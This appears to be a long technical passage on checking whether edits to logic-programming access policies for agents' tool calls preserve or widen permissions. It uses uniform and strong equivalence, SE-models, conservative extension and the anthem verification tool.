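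**Claim.** If Old entails every rule of New, then M(New ∪ R) ⊆ M(Old ∪ R) for every set R of Horn rules and facts.

**Proof.** Let M be the least model of Old ∪ R. M is a model of Old, and Old entails every rule of New, so M is a model of New. M is also a model of R, and therefore of New ∪ R. The least model of New ∪ R is a subset of every model of New ∪ R, including M.

The converse holds even if only facts are added. If New never derives more than Old, whatever facts are added to both, then Old entails every rule of New. To prove this for any one rule, we replace each variable with a fresh constant, a name that occurs nowhere else, and add the resulting conditions to both versions as facts. New then derives the rule's conclusion in one step, so Old must derive it too. Nothing else in Old mentions the fresh constants, so the same derivation works for any real agents or files in their place,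 which means Old entails the rule.

So if New is safe against all added facts, Old entails New's rules, and by the claim New is also safe against all added Horn rules. Uniform and strong equivalence therefore coincide for Horn policies. Eiter and colleagues state the result for the wider class of positive programs, which have no default negation but allow a rule to have several alternative conclusions.

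The claim requires the later rules to be Horn rules. Suppose Old suspends agents that are flagged and agents whose registration has expired, and New drops the rule about expiry:

```
Old:  suspended(A) :- flagged(A).
      suspended(A) :- expired(A).

New:  suspended(A) :- flagged(A).
```

Old entails New's only rule, so New never derives a suspension that Old doesn't. But rule 2 of the small policy lets assigned agents read files unless they are suspended. Together with that rule, the edit lets an assigned agent with an expired registration read files.

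### Sagiv's test

The converse proof doubles as an algorithm. Sagiv, in *Optimizing Datalog Programs*, showed that uniform equivalence of Datalog programs is decidable and used it to find rules that a program can do without. To test whether New ever derives more than Old:

1. Take a rule of New that is not in Old.
2. Replace each of its variables by a fresh constant, using the same constant wherever the same variable appears.
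3. Add the resulting conditions to Old as facts, leaving out today's facts.
4. Derive everything that follows.
5. If the rule's conclusion is among the results, the rule passes. If it isn't, the facts from step 3 are a counterexample.

New never derives more than Old, whatever Horn rules are added to both, if and only if every new rule passes. The procedure always ends, because a Datalog program with finitely many names can derive only finitely many statements. It may not end if the language has function symbols, which can build endlessly many names, such as `deputy(bot1)` and `deputy(deputy(bot1))`. Eiter and colleagues report that Maher proved uniform equivalence undecidable for such programs.

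Edit A adds `may_deploy(A) :- contractor(A).` We assume `contractor(k)` for a fresh agent k and run Old. Rule 1 requires `reviewed(k)` and `oncall(k)`, which we didn't assume, so `may_deploy(k)` does not follow. The edit fails the check, and the counterexample is an agent with a contractor credential and nothing else. The approver decides whether contractors should have this access.

Edit D adds `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A), mfa(A).` We assume all three conditions hold for k. Rule 1 derives `may_deploy(k)` from the first two, so the edit passes. New also keeps all of Old's rules, so the two versions are equivalent.

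But this result should worry an author who wanted to require a stronger login. Rule 1 still allows reviewed agents on call to deploy without one, so the new rule has no effect. If the author instead replaces rule 1 with the new rule, the edit still passes, but the test in the opposite direction fails because New does not derive `may_deploy(k)` from `reviewed(k)` and `oncall(k)` alone. This edit therefore removes access, as the author intended.

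Edit C replaces rule 1 with two rules. To test `trusted(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).`, we assume `reviewed(k)` and `oncall(k)`. Old derives `may_deploy(k)` but not `trusted(k)`, because it has no rule about `trusted`. This failure alone grants no tool call. To test `may_deploy(A) :- trusted(A).`, we assume `trusted(k)`, and Old derives nothing from it. This second failure is a possible grant, because anyone who can issue `trusted(k)`, or write a rule that concludes it, can let k deploy. If nobody outside the policy may define `trusted`, the counterexample can't occur, but the test can't take that restriction into account.

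Fresh constants work for conditions that match names. A condition such as `amount <= 50` is neither true nor false for a constant with no numerical value, so rules with numerical limits still need a solver like the ones in Cedar and Progent.

### Chains of delegation

Uniform containment is stricter than agreement on all input facts, and not only because of new helper predicates such as `trusted`. Consider a policy in which agents delegate their authority:

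```
Old:  acts_for(X,Y) :- delegates(X,Y).
      acts_for(X,Z) :- delegates(X,Y), acts_for(Y,Z).

New:  acts_for(X,Y) :- delegates(X,Y).
      acts_for(X,Z) :- acts_for(X,Y), acts_for(Y,Z).
```

If outsiders supply only `delegates` facts, the two versions agree, because each derives that X acts for Z exactly when a chain of delegations leads from X to Z. But the last rule of New fails Sagiv's test. Given `acts_for(k1,k2)` and `acts_for(k2,k3)`, Old derives nothing because both of its rules need a `delegates` fact. The counterexample is realistic if a court order or an administrator can establish `acts_for(k1,k2)` directly. New would then extend that authority along the chain, but Old would not.

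Every rule passes in the opposite direction. Given `delegates(k1,k2)` and `acts_for(k2,k3)`, New derives `acts_for(k1,k2)` and then `acts_for(k1,k3)`. So changing New back to Old is safe whatever Horn rules and facts are added later.

No general test can decide whether two recursive policies agree on all input facts. An operator who knows that only `delegates` facts will ever arrive might prefer such a test, since it would accept both directions. Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of Datalog queries, whether they agree on all databases, or whether one always returns everything the other returns. A query here is a program with one chosen predicate as its output, and a database supplies only input facts.

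Shmueli's proof translates context-free grammars, which are lists of rewriting rules that generate sets of strings, into Datalog queries. It encodes a string as a chain of facts, one for each symbol, and turns each grammar rule into a Datalog rule that recognises a stretch of the chain. Every answer to the query for grammar G₁ is then also an answer to the query for grammar G₂, on any database, exactly when G₂ generates every string that G₁ generates. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars, so none can decide for every pair of Datalog queries whether one always returns all the answers of the other.

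Shmueli also records a consequence, first noticed by Gaifman, that applies directly to policy edits. No algorithm can decide, for every Datalog query, whether removing one condition from one rule leaves the results unchanged. An algorithm can decide the easier question of whether a query can return anything on some database, so an operator can always find out whether a Datalog policy could ever allow a given tool.

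Policies without recursion are much easier to compare. We can replace each helper predicate with the conditions that define it until only input predicates remain. In edit C, this turns the two new rules into `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).`, which is identical to rule 1, so C agrees with the baseline on all input facts. After this unfolding, Sagiv's test also answers the question about input facts exactly.

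Containment on input facts is decidable if the old policy is non-recursive. A non-recursive Horn policy unfolds into a union of conjunctive queries, so the problem is to check a recursive Datalog program against that union. Barceló, Romero and Vardi describe this problem in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?* It is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially, which they call prohibitive. Uniform containment is a reasonable substitute. Every edit it accepts is also safe on input facts, though it sends some harmless edits, like the one from Old to New above, to a reviewer.

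### Why default negation needs a different logic

Entailment in ordinary logic is no longer a reliable test when rules contain `not`. Let `a` stand for access and `s` for suspension, and compare these two one-rule programs:

```
a :- not s.
s :- not a.
```

In classical logic, both rules are equivalent to "a or s", so each entails the other. But the first program's answer set is {a}, which grants access, while the second's is {s}, which suspends the agent.

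In 2001, Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde found that the right test is given by the logic of here-and-there, which Heyting had introduced in 1930 for other purposes. An interpretation in this logic has two worlds, "here" and "there", and everything true here is also true there. Heuer (2020), in *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs*, informally describes a statement as provably true if it is true here, possibly true if it is true only there, and false if it is true in neither world. The condition `not p` holds if p is false there, and a rule must hold in both worlds.

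Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde proved that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when their rules, read as formulas, are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there. In *Weight Constraints as Nested Expressions*, Ferraris and Lifschitz apply this theorem by writing each rule as an implication and checking whether each program's rules follow from the other's. In classical logic, "F or not F" holds for every F. The logic of here-and-there has only a weaker axiom, "F, or F implies G, or not G", so fewer equivalences hold.

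Turner, in *Strong Equivalence Made Easy*, restates the theorem in terms of the procedure for finding answer sets, which uses a candidate set Y to settle the negated conditions. Turner's SE-models (SE for strong equivalence) are pairs that record this procedure in more detail. A pair (X, Y) is an SE-model of a program if

- X is a subset of Y,
- Y satisfies every rule of the program, and
- X satisfies the Horn rules that remain after Y has settled the negated conditions.

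A set Y is an answer set of a program exactly when (Y, Y) is an SE-model of the program and there is no proper subset X of Y for which (X, Y) is also an SE-model. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same SE-models.

Horn programs have no negated conditions, so (X, Y) is an SE-model if X and Y are both models and X is a subset of Y. Two Horn programs with the same models therefore have the same SE-models, and they stay equivalent even if later rules contain `not` (default negation). This extends the result for edit D, whose two versions agree under any additions.

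### Edit B, pair by pair

Edit B drops `not suspended(A)` from rule 2. For one agent that is already assigned, the old rule reduces to `a :- not s.` and the new one to `a.` Cabalar, in *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs*, uses the same pair of programs to introduce the subject. With the two statements a and s, there are nine pairs in which X is a subset of Y:

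| Y | X | SE-model of `a :- not s.` | SE-model of `a.` |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | { } | No | No |
| {a} | { } | No | No |
| {a} | {a} | Yes | Yes |
| {s} | { } | Yes | No |
| {s} | {s} | Yes | No |
| {a, s} | { } | Yes | No |
| {a, s} | {a} | Yes | Yes |
| {a, s} | {s} | Yes | No |
| {a, s} | {a, s} | Yes | Yes |

In the rows with Y = {s}, the condition `not s` is false because s is in Y, so the rule `a :- not s.` drops out. No rules remain, so X can be any subset of {s}. The program `a.` has no pair with Y = {s} because {s} does not contain a.

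The old rule has seven SE-models and the new one has three, so the programs are not strongly equivalent. Both still have {a} as their only answer set, because in each column ({a}, {a}) is the only pair with Y = {a}, and no other Y appears only in the pair (Y, Y).

Adding the fact `s.` makes the two rules give different answer sets. Turner shows that the SE-models of two combined programs are the ones the programs share, so adding `s.` leaves only the pairs (X, Y) in which both X and Y contain s. The old rule keeps three pairs, which give the answer set {s}. The new rule keeps only ({a, s}, {a, s}), which gives the answer set {a, s}. Once somebody suspends the agent, the old policy refuses the read and the new policy allows it.

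Turner's proof also shows how to find such an addition. It starts with a pair (X, Y) that is an SE-model of one program but not of the other. If Y does not satisfy the other program, the addition consists of every statement in Y as a fact, which gives the fact `s.` for the pair ({s}, {s}) here. If Y does satisfy the other program, the addition consists of the statements in X as facts and, for every two statements that are in Y but not in X, rules that derive each from the other. Additions of these two kinds always suffice, so if no combination of facts and single-condition rules can separate two programs, no other addition can separate them.

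### Where facts are not enough

With default negation, two versions can agree under all added facts and still disagree under added rules. Suppose a policy has separate rules for flagged agents and for all others, perhaps because the two once had different conditions. An editor notices that both rules now do the same thing and merges them:

```
Old:  may_read(A) :- assigned(A), flagged(A).
      may_read(A) :- assigned(A), not flagged(A).

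New:  may_read(A) :- assigned(A).
```

The merge looks safe, since every agent is either flagged or not. Whatever facts anyone adds, both versions let exactly the same agents read, so they are uniformly equivalent.

Now the audit team adds a rule that flags every agent with read access, `flagged(A) :- may_read(A).` Under New, an assigned agent may read and gets a flag. Under Old, the policy has no answer set. If we guess that the agent has no flag, the second rule lets it read and the audit rule flags it. If we guess that it has a flag, the second rule drops out, and the remaining two rules each wait for the other, so nothing derives the flag. Heuer gives the same example in bare form, with `p :- q.` and `p :- not q.` against `p.`

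A single assigned agent is enough to leave the whole policy without an answer set, even for agents and tools unrelated to flags. An enforcement point that allows calls appearing in at least one answer set then refuses everything, but a naive implementation that allows calls appearing in every answer set allows everything, because no answer set exists to rule a call out. An enforcement point should therefore treat a policy with no answer sets as an error and refuse the call.

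The editor's reasoning relied on "flagged or not flagged", which is not valid in the logic of here-and-there. In that logic, a statement can be true "there" without being provable "here", as happens with `flagged` when it depends on `may_read`. The SE-models of Old and New differ by a single pair. For an assigned agent, with p for `may_read` and q for `flagged`, the pair ({ }, {p, q}) is an SE-model of Old but not of New.

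Eiter and colleagues found that uniform equivalence of finite programs depends on only some of the SE-models. It ignores an SE-model (X, Y) if there is another SE-model (X′, Y) with X ⊊ X′ ⊊ Y. Here ({p}, {p, q}) is an SE-model of both versions, so (∅, {p, q}) is ignored and the remaining pairs match. They also cite Pearce and Valverde's observation that restricting the logical form of the additions gives essentially only strong and uniform equivalence. An operator who lets other teams write even the simplest rules therefore needs strong equivalence.

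### Narrowings under default negation

Strong equivalence suits edits that should change nothing, such as a merge or a renaming. It is too strict for edits that narrow permissions, but a weaker guarantee is hard to get if later rules may negate any conclusion. Suppose New no longer derives some conclusion c that Old derives. If a rule later added to both grants a new call under the condition `not c`, New allows a call that Old refuses, although the edit only removed a conclusion. If later rules may contain `not c` for any c, the only edits that never lead to new grants are the ones that change nothing.

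A more useful guarantee is possible for policies with the deny-overrides rule, `allowed(C) :- permit(C), not deny(C).` Suppose separate groups of Horn rules define `permit` and `deny`. The groups may share input facts but no derived predicates, now or later, so permissions never depend on denials or the reverse. Then we can run Sagiv's test twice. The old permit rules must entail every new permit rule, so the edit adds no permissions. The new deny rules must entail every old deny rule, so the edit removes no denials. If both tests succeed, the new policy allows no call that the old one would not, even if the same Horn rules are later added to either group in both versions.

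Edit B fails in this form too. We can treat the suspension condition as a deny rule, `deny_read(A) :- suspended(A).`, which the edit deletes. When we assume `suspended(k)`, the new deny rules don't derive `deny_read(k)`, so the second test fails and returns a suspended agent as the counterexample.

### What the comparison costs

For ground programs, which contain names but no variables, strong equivalence is easier to decide than ordinary equivalence. Turner shows that deciding whether two programs have the same answer sets is Π₂ᴾ-hard, while deciding strong equivalence is in coNP, a class complexity theorists believe to be easier. If two programs are not strongly equivalent, some pair (X, Y) is an SE-model of exactly one of them, and a computer can check a proposed pair quickly. Checking a proposed difference in answer sets can take longer, because the computer may also have to rule out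 every smaller set.

Eiter and colleagues show that checking strong equivalence is coNP-complete and checking uniform equivalence is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Uniform equivalence is harder to check, even though it protects against fewer additions, because rules can have several alternative conclusions. In policies like the ones here, each rule has one conclusion, so checking uniform equivalence is also coNP-complete.

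Even coNP problems can take exponential time in the worst case, and replacing variables with names can make a program very large. A rule with three variables and a thousand possible names for each becomes a billion ground rules. Working with the variables directly is also hard. Eiter and colleagues report that strong equivalence over an unlimited supply of names is co-NEXPTIME-complete, which is far harder than coNP but still decidable. Uniform equivalence is undecidable in general, so Sagiv's decidable test does not extend to all policies with default negation. For those policies, an algorithm can always check strong equivalence, the stronger guarantee, but not uniform equivalence.

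### Tools for the test

Several tools automate the strong equivalence test by translating it into a problem that existing software can solve. Turner encodes the test as input for the answer set solver smodels, which finds no answer set exactly when the two programs are strongly equivalent. Cabalar reduces the test to classical logic. The SELP system also tests strong equivalence.

Heuer extended anthem, a translation tool, to handle programs with negation. It rewrites both programs as formulas of classical logic, with two copies of each statement, a for "here" and a′ for "there". For edit B, the translation amounts to:

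```
Old:     (not s' → a)  and  (not s' → a')
New:     a
Always:  a → a'  and  s → s'
```

The programs are strongly equivalent if Old and New have the same truth value whenever the last line holds. But here Old is true and New is false when s and s′ are true and a and a′ are false. These values correspond to the SE-model ({s}, {s}), which gave the counterexample above.

Anthem passes the formulas to an automated theorem prover. Heuer compared four provers on a range of examples and found CVC4 and Vampire the most suitable. The programs may contain variables and arithmetic, so the method can in principle handle rules with numerical limits. As with an SMT solver, failing to find a proof doesn't show that the versions differ.

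The theorem that Heuer used to justify the procedure was wrong as stated. Fandinno and Lifschitz, in *On Heuer's Procedure for Verifying Strong Equivalence*, noticed that it allowed interpretations in which arithmetic symbols have unusual meanings. For example, the facts `p(2+3)` and `p(5)` are strongly equivalent, but their formulas can differ if `+` means something other than addition. They restricted the theorem to ordinary arithmetic and proved that the procedure itself is correct. An operator who uses such a tool relies on this kind of proof as well as on the prover.

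Arithmetic also makes it risky to judge rules by eye. Lifschitz (2021), in *Here and There with Arithmetic*, gives an example in the language of the answer set tool gringo, where `1..X` stands for the numbers from 1 to X. In terms of access levels, it reads:

```
may_read(1..X) :- may_read(1..X), level(X).
```

The rule can grant more than the policy already grants, even though it looks redundant. In gringo, the interval in the condition means "at least one of these levels", while the interval in the conclusion means "all of these levels". From `may_read(2)` and `level(2)`, the rule therefore derives `may_read(1)`. A strong equivalence test against the policy without this rule would reveal the difference.

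### Strong equivalence and conflicts in access control

Moura's 2012 workshop paper, *Characterising Access Control Conflicts*, applied strong equivalence to access policies. Moura writes the policies as answer set programs and looks for conflicts within a policy, rather than differences between versions as in the comparisons above.

One of these conflicts is redundancy. A lower-priority policy π is redundant given higher-priority policies Π if π ∪ Π is strongly equivalent to Π, considering only additions written in the vocabulary of the access control model. Moura notes that a redundant policy is harmless at run time but often reflects a mistake in describing the security requirements. Edit D, whose new rule has no effect, is an example.

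Eiter and colleagues had introduced this restriction to a chosen vocabulary under the name relativised equivalence. An operator can use it to exclude additions about private helper predicates, but the test still compares whole answer sets, so edit C would fail because `trusted(bot1)` appears in only one of them. The restriction also raises the complexity of the test for ground programs from coNP-complete to Π₂ᴾ-complete in general.

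Moura's treatment of potential conflicts, in which two policies give opposite verdicts if their conditions hold together, is less successful. The proposed test adds a constraint that forbids allowing and denying the same request. If the result is strongly equivalent to a contradiction, the policy has a conflict. If the constraint makes no difference, the policy is safe. Most policies would fall between the two. Take one rule that allows staff and another that denies contractors:

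```
allow(A) :- staff(A).
deny(A)  :- contractor(A).
```

With no facts, nobody is both allowed and denied, so the constraint does not produce a contradiction. It does produce one when a contractor is on the staff, so the policy isn't safe either. No policy made only of Horn rules can be safe under this definition, because somebody could always add `allow(k)` and `deny(k)` as facts. The test would be more informative if it excluded direct additions to `allow` and `deny` and allowed only added facts about staff and contractors.

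## When does adding new vocabulary leave old permissions unchanged?

Edit C adds a predicate, `trusted`, for reviewed agents on call. The edit fails the strong equivalence test because `trusted(bot1)` appears in only one version's answer set, although no tool depends on that statement. To accept such edits, an operator can use conservative extension, a test that ignores the new predicate but still detects any change in the conclusions about the old predicates.

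### New words and old theorems

In classical logic, a theory is a set of statements, and its theorems are everything that follows from them. Suppose a theory T′ contains all of T and uses extra words. T′ is a conservative extension of T if every theorem of T′ that uses only T's words is already a theorem of T.

A definition always passes this test. Suppose we add "an agent is trusted exactly when it is reviewed and on call". Any proof that uses "trusted" to reach a conclusion in the old vocabulary still works if we replace "trusted" with "reviewed and on call" throughout.

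Other uses of a new word can change old permissions. For example, an edit might introduce the word "trusted" in two statements, "every reviewed agent is trusted" and "every trusted agent may deploy". Neither statement alone implies anything new in the old vocabulary, but together they imply that every reviewed agent may deploy, which would let bot2 deploy.

For answer sets, we compare the conclusions directly. Let V be the old vocabulary, and write S|V for the statements in S that use only V. New is a conservative extension of Old if

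```
{ S|V : S in AS(New) } = AS(Old)
```

The equality must hold in both directions because default negation can remove conclusions in the old vocabulary as well as add them. Building on a survey by Bonatti, Fandinno, Pearce and colleagues (2022) treat conservative extension as one of the basic problems for access policies in *Comparing the Reasoning Capabilities of Equilibrium Theories and Answer Set Programs*. When a policy grows, they want the old authorisations to remain valid and no loophole to allow something the old policy barred.

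Some authors ask for more. Harrison and Lierler (2016), in *First-Order Modular Logic Programs and their Conservative Extensions*, also require that no two answer sets of New become identical when restricted to V, so that the answer sets of the two versions match one to one. Suppose an edit makes either Ann or Ben the auditor:

```
auditor(ann) :- not auditor(ben).
auditor(ben) :- not auditor(ann).
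```

The small policy then has two answer sets, which differ only in who the auditor is. The one-to-one definition rejects this edit even though every grant stays the same. The one-to-one requirement matters to programmers who count or list solutions, but an operator who cares only about the old permissions doesn't need it.

A related notion, visible equivalence, ignores hidden statements and also requires a one-to-one match between the programs' answer sets. *Achieving compositionality of the stable model semantics for Smodels programs* reports that checking it is coNP-complete if the visible statements are enough to tell each program's answer sets apart. Checking strong equivalence for ground programs is also coNP-complete.

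### Edit C in full

Edit C replaces rule 1 with these two rules:

```
trusted(A)    :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).
may_deploy(A) :- trusted(A).
```

Only one rule concludes `trusted(A)`, so in every answer set `trusted(A)` holds exactly when `reviewed(A)` and `oncall(A)` do. Substituting those two conditions into the second rule gives rule 1. With today's facts, the new answer set is the old one plus `trusted(bot1)`, so restricting it to the old vocabulary gives the old answer set. Edit C is therefore a conservative extension, and the old and new answer sets correspond one to one.

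Lierler (2019), in *Strong Equivalence and Program Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs*, proves the general result for programs without variables. If a programmer replaces some combination of conditions with an atom that does not occur in the program, and adds a rule that derives the atom from that combination, the new program is a conservative extension of the original. Lierler notes that programmers do this very often, but knew of no earlier formal statement that it is correct.

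The original program can be any program, so it can include other teams' rules, even ones with default negation. Edit C therefore stays conservative as long as the other rules don't mention `trusted`. Harrison and Lierler prove a similar result for modular programs, where one module can replace another within any larger program that does not use the new predicates.

Now suppose an outside service issues the credential `trusted(bot2)`. There are then two ways to derive `trusted`, and substituting both into the deployment rule gives:

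```
may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).
may_deploy(bot2).
```

The credential has the same effect as giving bot2 direct permission to deploy, although bot2 is not on call. Under the old policy, the credential would have had no effect because no rule depends on `trusted`. This is consistent with Lierler's result, which requires the new atom to be absent from the rest of the program, including its facts.

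The guarantee for edit C therefore depends on `trusted` being a closed predicate, which means that no outside rule or credential may define it.

People don't always choose these helper names themselves. Suppose a rule lets an agent deploy if it is on call and some manager approves it:

```
may_deploy(A) :- oncall(A), approves(M,A), manager(M).
```

Programmers often speed up such a rule by moving the variable M into a helper:

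```
may_deploy(A)   :- oncall(A), has_approval(A).
has_approval(A) :- approves(M,A), manager(M).
```

Harrison and Lierler prove that this rewriting, called projection, is conservative, and Lierler proves that Projector, a system that automates it, is correct. But if `has_approval` stays open, anyone who can issue it as a credential can bypass the managers.

### Keeping a predicate closed

Nothing in the notation of a logic program marks a predicate as closed, so the software that loads rules and credentials has to enforce it. It needs three checks:

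1. When an edit introduces a name, the loader searches every rule file and all stored credentials for it. If the name is already in use, the loader rejects the edit.
2. The loader then reserves the name for the policy that introduced it, and rejects any rule from elsewhere that concludes it.
3. For each issuer of credentials, the loader keeps a list of the predicates that the issuer may assert. It drops every other statement, even one with a valid signature.

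The first check must also search credentials, because an edit can activate unused ones. Someone may have issued `trusted(bot2)` a year ago for another purpose, and it has had no effect because no rule used it. Edit C would make it grant permission to deploy as soon as the edit takes effect.

A list of allowed predicates is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the roster service may assert only `oncall`, it cannot assert any helper predicate added later. With a list of forbidden predicates, the service can assert a new helper until somebody adds that helper to the list.

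Another design keeps credentials out of the policy's own vocabulary. The loader stores each one as a statement about who said what, and the policy's author writes a rule for each kind of statement that the policy should accept:

```
oncall(A) :- says(roster, oncall, A).
```

A credential that asserts `trusted(bot2)` then becomes `says(issuer, trusted, bot2)`, which has no effect unless the author writes a rule to import it. The importing rules also form a readable list of everything outsiders can influence. This design still needs the second check, because another team could write a rule that derives `trusted` directly.

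Other teams may still want to use `trusted` in their own rules. Suppose one of them adds `may_read(A) :- trusted(A).` This rule can create a grant, but it doesn't change the definition of `trusted`. It is a separate edit, so comparing the policy that already contains edit C with and without the new rule will reveal any grant it creates.

### A condition that is easy to check

Many edits only add rules. Such an edit is a conservative extension if the added rules have only new predicates in their conclusions and use negation in layers.

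Negation is layered, or stratified, if we can give each predicate a level number such that a rule's conclusion is never on a lower level than its ordinary conditions and always on a higher level than its negated ones. No predicate can then depend on its own negation. For example, this edit sorts agents into two groups for a report:

```
privileged(A) :- may_deploy(A).
ordinary(A)   :- assigned(A), not privileged(A).
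```

Both conclusions are new, and we can put the old predicates on level 0, `privileged` on level 1 and `ordinary` on level 2.

The condition works because of the splitting-set theorem, which Lifschitz and Turner (1994) proved for answer set programs. A set U of atoms is a splitting set if every rule whose conclusion is in U also has all its conditions in U. The rules that lie entirely within U form the bottom of the program, and the remaining rules form the top. We can then find all the answer sets in three steps:

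1. Find an answer set X of the bottom.
2. Use X to settle every condition in the top that belongs to U, deleting the rules that can no longer apply.
3. Find an answer set Y of what remains of the top.

The union of X and Y is an answer set of the whole program, and every answer set of the program arises in this way.

For the reporting edit, U contains all statements about the old predicates. The bottom is the old policy, because its rules mention nothing else, and the top consists of the two new rules. The only answer set of the bottom contains `may_deploy(bot1)` and `assigned(bot1)`, so for bot1 the top becomes:

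```
privileged(bot1).
ordinary(bot1) :- not privileged(bot1).
```

Both rules are removed for bot2. The top therefore has one answer set, {`privileged(bot1)`}, and the whole program's answer set is the old one with `privileged(bot1)` added.

The same argument covers every edit that meets the condition. No new rule has a conclusion in U, so every answer set of New, restricted to the old vocabulary, is an answer set of Old. Layered rules always have exactly one answer set, which we can build one level at a time, as *Reactive Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes. Every answer set of Old therefore extends to exactly one answer set of New. Only the new rules need to be layered. The old policy may use negation in any way, because we solve it before the new rules.

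Rules or facts added later that use only old predicates join the bottom, so the argument still applies. With these edits, outside credentials about the new predicates can't change old permissions either. A credential `privileged(bot2)` would make the report wrong, but no rule that concludes an old predicate uses `privileged`. Edit C is more delicate because its second rule uses `trusted` to conclude `may_deploy`, an old predicate. So it also fails the simple condition, and its proof has to rely on the definition of `trusted`.

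### Why the layers matter

This rule also concludes only a new predicate:

```
q :- may_deploy(bot1), not q.
```

But `q` depends on its own negation, so no assignment of level numbers works. The old vocabulary is still a splitting set, and the bottom still has its one answer set, in which bot1 may deploy. Since that condition holds, we can remove it from the new rule, which leaves `q :- not q.` as the top. This has no answer set. If we assume that q is false, the rule derives it, and if we assume that q is true, the rule is removed and nothing derives q. The whole policy therefore has no answer set.

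In general, the rule removes every answer set in which bot1 may deploy and leaves the others unchanged. It has the same effect as the constraint `:- may_deploy(bot1).`, which has no conclusion and forbids its condition from holding. Erdogan and Lifschitz proved that adding a constraint eliminates the answer sets that violate it. *Reasoning about Cardinal Directions between 3-Dimensional Extended Objects using Answer Set Programming* (2020) uses this result in its proofs.

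Removing answer sets can create a grant. Suppose a policy combines the earlier pair of rules, which makes either bot1 or bot2 primary, with the rule `may_deploy(A) :- primary(A).` The policy has two answer sets, one in which bot1 may deploy and one in which bot2 may. If the enforcement point allows only calls permitted in every answer set, neither agent can deploy. Adding the rule for `q` removes the answer set in which bot1 is primary, so bot2 can now deploy, even though the new rule mentions only bot1.

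Layering is sufficient but not necessary for preserving the old answer sets. The two auditor rules preserve all of them without being layered. A program can check for layers quickly by drawing an arrow between predicates for each condition and looking for a cycle that contains a negation. An edit that creates such a cycle may be harmless, but it needs further review.

### Private predicates and later additions

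An operator may want a guarantee that covers later rules and also ignores private predicates. Two separate restrictions make this possible. One, familiar from relativised equivalence, limits the vocabulary A of the later additions, and the other limits the vocabulary B in which we compare the results. Eiter, Tompits and Woltran, in *On Solution Correspondences in Answer-Set Programming*, introduced a general framework that allows both. In the notation of the earlier comparisons, Old and New are strongly equivalent relative to A and projected onto B if

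```
AS(New ∪ R)|B = AS(Old ∪ R)|B
for every set R of rules and facts over A
```

Here `AS(...)|B` means we restrict every answer set to B. According to *Relativized hyperequivalence of logic programs for modular programming* (2009), the limit on additions had already appeared in 2004 in work by Woltran and by Inoue and Sakama.

Edit C needs both restrictions:

| Later additions may use | We compare | Edit C | Reason |
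|---|---|---|---|
| Any predicate | Whole answer sets | Fails | `trusted(bot1)` appears only in the new answer set |
| Old predicates | Whole answer sets | Fails | `trusted(bot1)` appears only in the new answer set |
| Any predicate | Old predicates | Fails | Adding `trusted(bot2)` lets bot2 deploy |
| Old predicates | Old predicates | Passes | Substitution always gives back rule 1 |

For edits meant to narrow a policy, the equality becomes a containment, and its direction is easy to get wrong. If the enforcement point allows a call only when it appears in every answer set, adding answer sets can only remove grants, so a narrowing is safe if every restricted answer set of Old is also one of New. If a single answer set is enough to allow a call, every restricted answer set of New must instead be one of Old. Fandinno, Pearce and colleagues prove that the containment reverses between these two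 cases.

They also call one policy at least as strong as another if it refuses everything the other refuses, and they offer the containment as a sufficient test. When every answer set must agree, we also need to check that Old has an answer set. If it has none, the containment holds trivially, but an enforcement point that treats a missing answer set as an error refuses everything under Old and may allow calls under New.

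### External equivalence and the anthem tool

Operators often know which facts will arrive from outside and which conclusions the enforcement point reads. *External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) uses this knowledge to define a form of equivalence that software can check. The operator writes a "user guide" that lists the input predicates, the output predicates and any assumptions about the inputs. Every other predicate is private. Two programs are externally equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every input the guide permits.

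For edit C, the guide would be:

```
input: reviewed/1.     input: oncall/1.
input: assigned/1.     input: suspended/1.
output: may_deploy/1.  output: may_read/1.
```

The `/1` means the predicate has one argument. Today's four facts are inputs, so they stay out of both programs. `trusted` isn't on the list, so it is private, and no permitted input can contain `trusted(bot2)`. The guide effectively specifies which predicates are closed, and the loader has to enforce this.

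The definition forbids rules that conclude an input predicate, so an operator can't test the effect of an outside credential by adding `trusted` to the inputs. The new program needs a separate input and a rule such as `trusted(A) :- trusted_credential(A).` The two versions then differ, and bot2 is a counterexample.

Anthem, the translation tool that Heuer extended for strong equivalence, can now check external equivalence too. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Anthem 2.0*, combine several earlier prototypes into one system. The tool first turns each group of rules with the same conclusion into an "if and only if" statement, a step called completion. Leaving out `may_read`, which doesn't change, edit C gives:

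```
Old:  may_deploy(A) <-> reviewed(A) and oncall(A)

New:  trusted(A)    <-> reviewed(A) and oncall(A)
      may_deploy(A) <-> trusted(A)
```

Anthem then assumes the definitions of the private predicates and uses the theorem prover Vampire to derive each version's definition of the outputs from the other's. For edit C, one substitution is enough in each direction.

Completion is accurate only for some programs. Suppose one rule derives `trusted(A)` from `vouched(A)` and another derives `vouched(A)` from `trusted(A)`. The program derives neither, but its completion also allows both to be true. Anthem therefore requires tight programs, in which no predicate depends on itself through a chain of conditions without negation. It also rules out recursion among private predicates. The delegation policy from the previous section derives `acts_for` from `acts_for`, so anthem will not check its external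 equivalence. A user can override the tightness check after proving by hand that the program meets a weaker condition, local tightness. The tool does not support aggregates either, so it can't handle a rule that counts approvals.

Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues tested anthem 2.0 with a limit of five minutes per problem. Anthem checked a graph-colouring program against a logical specification in about a tenth of a second. Comparing a simple program for finding prime numbers with a faster one that uses square roots timed out until they supplied intermediate lemmas, then took about 29 seconds on eight cores. A planning problem also timed out without lemmas but took about 8 seconds with one. Edits like C are much simpler than these examples. If anthem finds no proof, an operator should treat the edit as unverified and either add lemmas or look for a counterexample.

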